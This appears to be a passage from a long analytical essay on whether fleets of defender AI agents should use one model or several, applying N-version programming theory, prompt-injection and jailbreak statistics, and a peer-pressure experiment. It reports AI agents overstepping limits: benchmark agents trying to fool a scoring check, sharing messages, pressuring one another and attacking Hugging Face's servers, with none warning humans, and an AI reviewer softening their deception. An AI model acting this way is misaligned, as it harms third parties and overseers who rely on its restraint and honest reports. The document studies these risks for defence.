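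Each new developer is one more company whose staff, accounts and servers an attacker might reach, and an operator has to check them all. The cost depends on how thorough the checks are. Ten quick checks might cost no more than one thorough inspection, but they would probably be less useful. However, an operator with a single supplier has no other model ready if that supplier fails or withdraws its product.

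### The co-failure ceiling

Chen's main interest was in what several models can achieve together. A system that always passes on an answer from one of its models, whether it picks a model for each question or takes a vote, cannot be right when every model is wrong. If all of them are wrong on a share β of the questions, the system's accuracy cannot exceed

1 − β.

Chen calls β the co-failure rate. If one pitch in a hundred turned every model in a mixed fleet, no method of choosing among the models' answers would stop that pitch.

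Comparing models in pairs does not reveal β. Chen gives an example of three models that are each wrong half the time. Any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if they failed independently. All three might still never be wrong together, or they might be a quarter of the time, whereas full independence would give one eighth. So an operator can test every pair, find nothing alarming, and still have a fleet that fails all at once.

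The study's best-known figure was wrong. The June 2026 version reported that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, which gave a β of 5.2%. A September correction on the study's project page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), changed the count to 0 of 330 after an audit traced 16 of the 17 cases to faulty grading and one to an answer that was cut short. TeckNexus still repeats the old figure.

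Chen also found weaker evidence of shared failures elsewhere. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 programming problems. On 79 science questions without multiple-choice options, all failed on 10, as marked by a panel of five language models. That count falls to 3 if an answer needs only one judge's approval to be marked correct, and rises to 19 if it needs all five. Given the errors in MATH-500, it would be unwise to rely heavily on any of these numbers. Like the results of Bommasani and colleagues, they also concern ordinary errors, not attacks.

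The results on voting are stronger evidence for keeping one model. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On the difficult multiple-choice test, the vote scored 10 percentage points lower on average, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. On an easier mix of tests it scored 2 points lower, though the faulty grading of the MATH-500 questions in that mix may have affected the result.

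Choosing a model for each question did not help either. On the easier mix, perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%, but none of the four routers Chen tried reliably achieved any of that gain. One router, a small language model given a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

Diversity did help among models of similar ability. Three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average, and they scored higher in all 60 ways that Chen divided the data. A different way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that could have been chance. If an operator wants several models to decide together, these results support using two or three good ones rather than a large collection. They are less relevant to a fleet in which each agent works alone, because those agents never vote.

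### Every model is another way in

The strongest objection to diversity is that a recruiter can choose whom to approach. A recruiter facing one model needs a pitch that works on that model, but one facing ten can get inside with a pitch that works on any of them, so the difficulty depends on the least robust of the ten. Schneier concluded that a diverse network is less secure for this reason. For example, if a hostile AI wants one file that any of the power companies' agents can open, adding a weak model to the fleet helps only the hostile AI.

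In the networks that Schneider studied, computers inside a protected group trusted one another more than they trusted outsiders, so an attacker who took over one could then reach the rest. Defender AIs that work together may have the same weakness. A turned agent could exploit the others' belief that it was still on their side, without having to recruit them. It could tell them that an alarm was false, or approve a change that needs two signatures.

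One reply to this case is that an attacker who gets into part of a fleet does not control all of it. Bradner (2004) pointed out that if an organisation used operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code, an attack on one of them would put only about 10% of its machines at risk, though he conceded that it might be an important 10%. He also thought the point irrelevant in practice, because it was next to impossible to find more than three suitable systems. Language models are now easier to find, and Chen's test included 67 of them, but models from different vendors may still share weaknesses.

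The value of the other 90% depends on whether they can take over the work. In Communications of the ACM's *Inside Risks Columns, 2007* (2007), the software engineer David Parnas wrote that diversity helps only if this condition is met. Two pumps of different makes are safer than two of the same make if either one is enough and they don't share a power supply. But when a Canadian tax system failed and nobody could file a return, different software in Ireland's tax system would not have helped. Similarly, if each power company's agents can protect only that company and one company loses its defenders, its customers gain nothing from the other companies using different models. The country as a whole still gains, because it loses only one company's defences.

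Parnas warned, also in Communications of the ACM, that systems that have to work together can fail because they differ. An update to one may remove something another relies on, and then each supplier blames the other. A mixed fleet whose agents constantly hand work to one another would be much more exposed to this than a fleet of separate teams.

The operator can limit misplaced trust with either kind of fleet. Schneider recommended giving each machine only the access its task requires, and no longer accepting requests just because they come from inside the group. For defender AIs, this could mean that no agent may switch off an alarm just because another agent says to. These limits confine a turned agent to roughly the damage its own permissions allow, and a mixed fleet keeps most of its advantage against a recruiter who needs many agents at once. If the recruiter needs only one agent, the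 operator is better off running the whole fleet on the model that is hardest to turn.

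## The case that different models would fail together anyway

Mixing models protects a fleet against a single pitch only if a pitch that turns one model often fails on the others. Software engineers once had a similar hope for N-version programming, a method dating from 1978 in which several teams write the same program without talking to one another. All the versions run on the same input, and the system goes by the majority of their outputs. The engineers expected every team to make mistakes but hoped the teams would make different ones.

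If two versions of a program each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together on only one input in a million. Airbus used two programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310, and the Swedish railways used a pair around Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. Some advocates of this approach thought each version could therefore be of lower quality, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

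### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) was the first proper test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each version, because a common set might have weeded out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

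The students' programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Knight and Leveson used these failure rates to work out how often two or more programs should fail on the same input if their failures were independent. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that none fails is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

If the 27 programs failed independently, the chance of two or more failing on the same input would be 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, where *P*₀ is the chance that none fail and *P*₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Over a million inputs, that would produce 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99%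 confidence.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. These shared faults involved both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same bad habits from the same teachers. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

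Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students disputed the result. They blamed a "casual programming process" and inadequate testing, and said that identical faults had been rare in their own latest experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted faults that looked alike and had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs had often made both fail on the same inputs. Two models might likewise fall for the same pitch for different reasons, so evidence that they work differently inside would not prove that a mixed fleet is safe.

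The best evidence in this exchange came from a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics took part, and the method was close to the one the critics had recommended. The experiment also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk), which another critic co-wrote, still called the correlation of faults debatable. The strength of the correlation in other projects is certainly debatable, but the evidence against full independence is strong.

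The extra versions still helped. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the published failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on only about one. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain that people who cite the experiment against diversity tell only part of the story, though they add that some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

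In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the students' original specification to AI coding agents running on 23 models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs in a million, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using three programming languages seems to have made little difference. By Shape of Code's count, at least two programs failed together on 426 inputs in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust, so at least 416 of the 429 inputs must have caused joint failures in all three languages. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

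Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but also note that the models share training data, which may be another cause. A larger study suggests that mixing models still helps more than mixing prompts or programming languages. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

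### Why separate work does not produce separate failures

Even teams that share no teachers, books or training data should be expected to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this under very general conditions. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the versions people might write that fail on input *x*. Someone picks two versions separately and at random. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². For an input that also arrives at random, the chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs:

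E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so E[θ]² is the chance that both versions would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, the two versions fail together more often than independent ones would.

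A failure by one version of a program suggests that the input was hard, so other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight-control software. Every team will find it harder to program a landing in severe wind shear than level flight in good weather. If one team's program fails, the plane is more likely to be in wind shear, so another team's program is more likely to fail too.

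For defender AIs, θ(*x*) becomes the share of possible models that pitch *x* would turn. Suppose that 90% of pitches turn 2% of models and the other 10% turn half of them. A random pitch then turns a random model 6.8% of the time. Independence would predict that it turns two models 0.46% of the time, but the actual chance is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%.

A pitch that has turned one model has a 37% chance of turning another, compared with 6.8% for an untried pitch. This corresponds to a correlation *r* of 0.33.

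The argument from Eckhardt and Lee assumes only that some pitches are more persuasive than others, which is hard to deny. People who doubt the value of diversity usually point instead to shared training, since today's models learn from much the same text and sometimes from one another's output. That shared training, and the overlap that researchers have measured between the errors of different language models, would make the models even more likely to fail together.

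But the formula doesn't give the size of the effect. If half of all pitches turned 6% of models and the other half turned 7.6%, the average would again be 6.8%, but the chance of turning two models would be only 0.47%, almost the same as under independence. The claim that a mixed fleet would fail together therefore depends on how much real pitches differ in strength, which has to be measured. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on this for software either. In an example with invented numbers that they thought reasonable, a system needed 17 versions to reach a target that five independent versions would have reached.

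### The recruiter chooses the pitch

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random, as radar echoes more or less do. A recruiter would send the best pitch available. If that pitch is among the 10% of pitches that turn half of all models, it has a 25% chance of turning both models in a randomly chosen pair, which is ten times the chance for a random pitch and 54 times what it would be if models failed independently.

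Measuring the correlation between models over random pitches can therefore badly understate the danger. If one pitch in a million would turn 90% of models, it would have almost no effect on the average success rate or the correlation, and an operator who tested 10,000 random pitches would have a 99% chance of never seeing it. A recruiter who found it would have an 81% chance of turning both of two models.

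The recruiter has to find a strong pitch first, but the same variation in strength makes this easier. Suppose the recruiter tests pitches on two models with published weights. In the example with 2% and 50%, about one random pitch in 39 would turn both models, and a pitch that did would have a 98.6% chance of being a strong one. It would have about a 49% chance of turning any third model, even one the recruiter had never been able to test. This assumes that the test models are no easier to turn than the defenders, which may well be false if the operator has chosen its models carefully.

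The table compares a fleet that runs on one model with a fleet split equally between two, assuming that all copies of a model turn together.

| Outcome | Random pitch | Strong pitch |
|---|---|---|
| One model: whole fleet turns | 6.8% | 50% |
| Two models: whole fleet turns | 2.5% | 25% |
| Two models: at least half the fleet turns | 11.1% | 75% |

On these numbers, adding a second model halves the chance that even a strong pitch turns the whole fleet, so it is wrong to say that a mixed fleet would fail together anyway. The advantage shrinks if the recruiter has more pitches. With ten strong pitches that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one turns the whole fleet is 99.9% with one model and 94% with two.

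Adding models can even do harm if they decide by majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee showed that extra versions of a program make a majority vote less reliable on any input that more than half of all versions get wrong. A pitch that turns 60% of models would win over a majority of three randomly chosen models 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68% of the time.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

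Eckhardt and Lee treated all versions as products of the same process, so an input that is hard for one team is hard for every team. A manager can change that by making teams work differently, for instance with different programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Let θ_A(*x*) be the share of versions written with method A that fail on input *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the share for method B. If a system has one version of each kind, both fail with probability

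E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance Cov(θ_A, θ_B) is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose that two ways of training a defender AI leave different weaknesses.

| Share of all pitches | Models turned, training A | Models turned, training B |
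|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% |
| 80% | 2% | 2% |

A random pitch still turns 6.8% of models of each kind. But it turns both models in a mixed pair only 0.23% of the time, half as often as it would if the two failed independently. The recruiter's choice of pitch also matters much less, because even the best pitch has only a 1% chance of turning both models, compared with 25% before.

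This protection works only against a single pitch. If each pitch works or fails independently, a recruiter who sends one strong pitch of each kind to both models has about a 26% chance of turning both. If the models had opposite weaknesses, the recruiter would need to prepare and deliver two good pitches, which would take more work and give the defenders another chance to notice.

There is little evidence that negative covariance occurs in practice. Littlewood and Miller found positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found negative correlation in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. A more modest result is probably more useful, which is that if two methods are equally reliable but different inputs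 are hard for each, a pair with one version from each method will on average fail together less often than a pair made by the same method, even if the covariance is positive. This doesn't always hold for majority votes among three versions, where mixing methods can make the vote less reliable.

Models would fail together less often than independent ones only if their training met several conditions. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) takes three from Littlewood and Miller's theory: the design choices must be unrelated, the failures they lead to must have different causes, and no method may be better than the others overall. For two defender AIs, this would mean that each resists unusually well the pitches that work best on the other, and that neither is much easier to turn. For example, one developer might train mainly against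 appeals to authority and another mainly against false reports of an emergency. But if both start from the same human writing and train against the same kinds of manipulation, their models are more likely to be vulnerable to the same pitches.

Testing may also make models more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version more reliable while reducing the differences between them. If two developers train against the same public collection of attacks, the pitches that still work will tend to be ones that neither developer thought of. Knight and Leveson similarly suspected that shared faults are more likely than others to survive testing.

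A developer could instead train models not to fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) describes an attempt to do this with image classifiers by adding a term to the training objective that was meant to reduce the correlation between their failures. Separately trained networks had turned out to be far from independent. The correlation never fell below about 0.23, even among images about which the networks were similarly uncertain. Doing the same for defender AIs would require one developer to train both models, or rivals to tell each other which pitches work on their models.

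An operator would then have to check that the training had worked. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, even 99% confidence that fewer than one pitch in 1,000 turns both models would take about 4,600 test pitches without a joint success. The result would apply only to pitches like those tested, and a recruiter would be looking for one the operator had not tried.

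## Whether identical copies give the same answer

Fresh copies of a model in the same set-up have the same chance of turning when they read a given pitch, but they can still give different answers because of sampling, the random choice of tokens. People who expect one pitch to turn a whole fleet assume that the copies respond alike. In this section, *q*(*x*) is the chance that a fresh copy turns when it reads pitch *x*. This chance depends on the rest of the configuration, so each *q*(*x*) applies to one set-up, such as a network monitor with the standard instructions and an empty memory.

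Suppose that *q*(*x*) is 0.3 and a recruiter sends the pitch once to 1,000 copies in the same configuration. On average 300 will turn, and 19 times out of 20 the number will be between about 270 and 330. Most copies refuse the pitch even though they have the same weights as the ones that turn, but the operator still loses nearly a third of the fleet.

| *q*(*x*) | Average number turned out of 1,000 | Chance that at least one turns | Average number turned after ten rounds | Chance that three given copies all turn |
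|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 63% | 10 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.01 | 10 | almost certain | 96 | 1 in a million |
| 0.3 | 300 | almost certain | 972 | 2.7% |
| 0.98 | 980 | almost certain | 1,000 | 94% |

The figures for ten rounds assume that copies forget earlier attempts and that nobody steps in. If so, a recruiter can keep sending a mediocre pitch. The last column matters to an operator who requires several copies to approve a dangerous action. If three copies read the pitch separately and all must approve, a pitch with a *q*(*x*) of 0.3 succeeds 2.7% of the time, even though the copies are identical. The extra approvals do little to stop a pitch with a *q*(*x*) of 0.98.

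The average success rate of pitches does not tell an operator how far copies fail together. Suppose that pitches work 1% of the time on average. Perhaps every pitch has a *q*(*x*) of 1%, or one pitch in 30 has a *q*(*x*) of 30% and the others never work, or one in 100 always works. Once a pitch has turned one copy, its chance of turning the next is 1% in the first case, 30% in the second and 100% in the third. In general that chance is

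E[*q*²] / E[*q*],

and the correlation between two copies is

*r* = Var(*q*) / (E[*q*](1 − E[*q*])).

Eckhardt and Lee used this algebra for separately written programs. Here it is applied to copies of one model, so whether a pitch that turns one copy will turn the rest depends on how much *q*(*x*) varies from pitch to pitch.

### Luck and fixed weakness

The best public data on this come from tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message that an agent reads while doing other work. A recruiter could deliver a pitch in the same way. Some of these tests record how often attackers succeed within a given number of attempts, which helps to separate bad luck from fixed weaknesses. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

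1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A real success rate that rises more slowly than this suggests that some targets are much weaker than others.

VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in coding tasks 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63.0% at 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% at 10 attempts and 99% at 100. The gap at 100 attempts is too large to be due to rounding. One simple explanation that fits all three numbers almost exactly is that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against about 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. Other mixtures would fit too, but they would all need a good number of targets against which attacks hardly ever succeed.

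VentureBeat seems to have attached these figures to the wrong test. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports much lower rates for coding: 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200 when the model reasons at length before acting, and 0.7% and 17.5% when it doesn't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the three higher figures to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which is more plausible because Anthropic describes a Gray Swan benchmark with results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan built that benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models in a public contest, so the high rates come from unusually strong attacks.

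The correct coding figures show the same pattern even more clearly. If every attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, the attacker would have a 45% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, but the actual figure was 10%.

For its newer models, Anthropic also reports how many test scenarios the attacker broke at least once, which makes the comparison easier. The attacker was an automated system that made 200 attempts at each scenario. The table covers models that reasoned at length and had no extra safeguards. It compares their results with what we would expect if every scenario were equally easy to break.

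| Model and type of task | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken if all were equally weak | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | about 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | about 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, operating a computer | 7.14% | 14 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | about 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

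In the last row, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the AI were equally vulnerable in every scenario, the successes would almost never all fall in one. Most of the vulnerability is therefore specific to particular situations, and every copy that an operator puts in such a situation shares it. This supports the view that copies fail together.

Against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, about 12% of attempts succeeded in the 23 scenarios that the attacker broke. This doesn't show that a successful text would work on every copy. It could mean that 12% of the texts work every time and the rest never do, or that every text works 12% of the time. The first possibility is much worse for a fleet, because a recruiter could find a text that always works and send it to every copy. To tell which is true, a tester has to send the same text to many fresh copies.

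Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser may come close to this. Professional testers planted attacks in 129 environments, and Anthropic made 10 attempts in each. If every attempt in an environment repeated the same attack, as Anthropic's description suggests, the last column below estimates how often an attack that worked on one copy would work on another.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Environments broken | Success rate in those environments |
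|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 13% |

For the first three models, an attack that has worked once works again about half the time. With Claude Opus 5, a random attack would turn about 37 copies out of 1,000 on average, but one that had already turned a copy would turn more than 400, which corresponds to a correlation *r* of about 0.4. Claude Sonnet 5's failures look more like chance. Only about 12 of the 1,290 attempts against it succeeded, spread over 9 environments, so at least 6 of those environments had just one success in 10 attempts.

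These estimates are rough. The last column includes an environment only if at least one attack succeeded there, which raises the figure, and the results for the two most robust models come from about ten environments each. The attacks also tried to get an agent to take one harmful action, which is less than persuading it to work for someone else. And the models ran without the safeguards that a real operator would probably add. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments.

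The rates could also be too low. In the coding tests, the automated attacker had practised on an earlier set of models, so one that practised on Claude Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic argues that the tests favour attackers in other ways, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with every attempt. This argument is weaker for a uniform fleet, because the recruiter may be able to learn the standard configuration and rehearse on a private copy.

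Few other developers publish enough to repeat this analysis. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from 2026, Anthropic showed how attack success rose with the number of attempts, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. Anthropic's document also gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark of hidden instructions, attacks on that model succeeded 3.1% of the time at one attempt and 20.0% within 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 38%, so this model also seems to have weaknesses that persist across attempts. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.2% to 2.0% on the same benchmark, against an expected 3% or so, but at such low rates rounding could account for much of the gap.

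The type of task can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, but single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a computer through its screen. An operator therefore can't assume that a rate published for one type of task is the *q*(*x*) of a defender AI that does another.

### Arguments and examples from teammates

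In an experiment, the security company Check Point sent the same messages to the same model hundreds of times. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes how he and his colleagues placed an agent on a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The agent had to write a report that required a file in that folder, so it could obey only by saying that it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten simulated teammates. Check Point wrote all their messages in advance so that it could change one thing at a time.

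The team measured how often the agent opened the folder. For a fixed set of messages, this rate is the same kind of quantity as *q*(*x*), although the agent was breaking a rule rather than changing sides.

| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent broke the rule | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that obeying cost more than a brief look | 9% | 33% |
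| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% | 33% |
| One agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 48% | 33% |
| Four agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 74% | 44% |
| Eight agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 98% | 44% |

Every run used the same weights, but the rate ranged from 9% to 98% depending on what the agent read. At most of these rates, two copies reading the same board would often have acted differently. With eight reversals, they would nearly always have acted alike, so requiring three copies to agree would have given almost no protection.

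The arguments made the agent more obedient to the rule. When a teammate set out the costs and benefits, the agent answered that the rule was "categorical". Of the principles of influence that Burkett describes for recruiting spies, reciprocation backfired here and social proof worked extremely well. Laurmaa suggests that an agent can easily recognise pressure from someone who argues for breaking a rule from the start, whereas a teammate who first agrees and then changes course seems to have learned something new. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

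The most dangerous pitch to a fleet may therefore be indirect. A recruiter who turns a few copies, or fakes messages from them, could influence the others without asking them for anything. Even without a recruiter, four or five agents out of ten would break the rule at the starting rate of 44%. If the others saw them do so after agreeing to obey, their own rate might rise to about 74%. Check Point found that messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, though it did not publish a run in which rule-breaking spread this way through a whole team of live agents.

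In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason, so its own account would not have revealed the cause. About nine times in ten it gave no explanation, and otherwise it cited an unverified message that the restriction had ended. An operator who questioned the turned copies one by one could easily miss what they had in common.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Check Point sells a product that blocks this kind of behaviour, and the article ends by recommending it. The team tested only one model, which it did not name. It also adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time, because an agent near 50% is easier to push in either direction. A defender AI that starts out breaking the rule 1% of the time might change much less, and opening a folder to finish a report is very different from helping an intruder. The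 direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size, since the model and task stayed the same throughout each series and only the messages changed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many copies of one model faced a similar choice that no one had scripted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many had unknowingly received impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw.

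While looking for a way to cheat, some of these agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. A team from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought.

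The agents attacked because of a shared mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they had read in a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring system would check how they got them. They hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show them how to fool this check. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents could have submitted the flags for full marks. Hundreds of agents acted on this wrong belief for days, and they did not correct it even though they constantly exchanged messages.

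The share that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | tens of thousands | a few per cent at most |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |

Many agents probably never saw the board, so the low share in the first row doesn't mean that most refused. The middle row includes agents that were not active when the attack began. The last row comes closest to measuring how copies respond to the same opportunity, and it suggests a very high participation rate. Participation rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

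Most of the agents joined the attack because they had the same problem and saw the same possible solution, and they did not need another agent to recruit them. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scoring system or access to it, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels closely. These results fit Anderson's idea of a sudden turn without a separate message to each agent better than they fit a successful pitch.

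Some agents did act as recruiters, but for a different purpose. A leading agent told others to find agents that were running out of time and persuade them to try risky experiments, which could ruin the volunteer's task but might teach the group something. The recruiters adapted their appeals to each agent. One agent had tried to put its experiment off for two hours. A recruiter told it that its own score was already lost, that its sacrifice would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its promise. In its reasoning, the agent then weighed its reluctance against fairness to the others and decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

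Appeals of that kind need work for each target, so they are weak evidence that one text can turn a fleet. But they show that copies of a model can persuade one another effectively, and that an agent may give way on the second request after stalling on the first. Repeated attempts would then be more likely to succeed than assumed in the table of ten rounds.

Very few agents refused. METR describes one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because it saw that as a serious ethical risk, but continued the attack in other ways. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. An agent called 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed. Yet 38148c was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face passwords and the first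 way into the company's servers.

No agent warned a human, including those that refused. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered it, and all of them dropped the idea because reporting was not their task or because they saw no easy way to do it. This weakens the argument that a uniform fleet can protect itself by sharing warnings, although an operator can give a defender AI a reporting channel and clear instructions to use it, which these agents lacked.

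The incident is still imperfect evidence about pitches. The agents on the board were self-selected, since agents that solved their tasks or accepted failure had less reason to look for it. The attack seemed to serve a goal they shared, whereas a defender AI would have to act against its goal. Their job was to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in some cases, so they may have taken messages on the board as legitimate instructions. But no hostile recruiter was choosing the strongest pitch, so the result could understate how well a real attack would work.

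The effect of shared weights is also hard to separate from that of shared messages. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that the task was "impossible, peers doing it", and continued. Laurmaa presents this line as a message to other agents, but METR quotes it as private reasoning, which makes it better evidence of why the agent continued than a message would be. Measuring the effect of the weights alone would require giving many isolated copies the same task and the same way into Hugging Face, then counting how many used it. That isn't possible at present because OpenAI has deactivated and locked away the model that most of the agents ran on.

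The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack. This weakness matters for anyone who wants AI to guard AI, because METR found that the reviewer often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent hid malicious code behind a harmless description, and the reviewer did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second reviewer said the first might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was, and gave the approval of the other agents on the board as one reason. METR saw no sign that the reviewers were lying but could not rule it out.

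About 95% of the attackers ran on the research model that OpenAI later locked away, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made up about 10% of the agents that had used the board (122 of the 1,196 records in the last and fullest set METR received). Taken at face value, these figures mean roughly 30% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the others. Sol may have been less willing to attack, or fewer of its agents may have been running on 11 July.

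## Whether a pitch carries over to other models

Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that a pitch that has turned one developer's model is more likely than an untried one to turn another's, but it doesn't establish how much more likely. Nearly all the evidence on the size of that difference comes from attack strings and exam questions, with only a little from the kind of arguments a recruiter would make.

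### Attacks made for one model and tried on another

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In 2023, Zou and co-authors showed that some jailbreaks transfer, meaning they also work on models they weren't developed on. Models from that time are long out of date, and later results are more mixed. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) call transfer inconsistent and hard to predict, especially against models with a lot of safety training.

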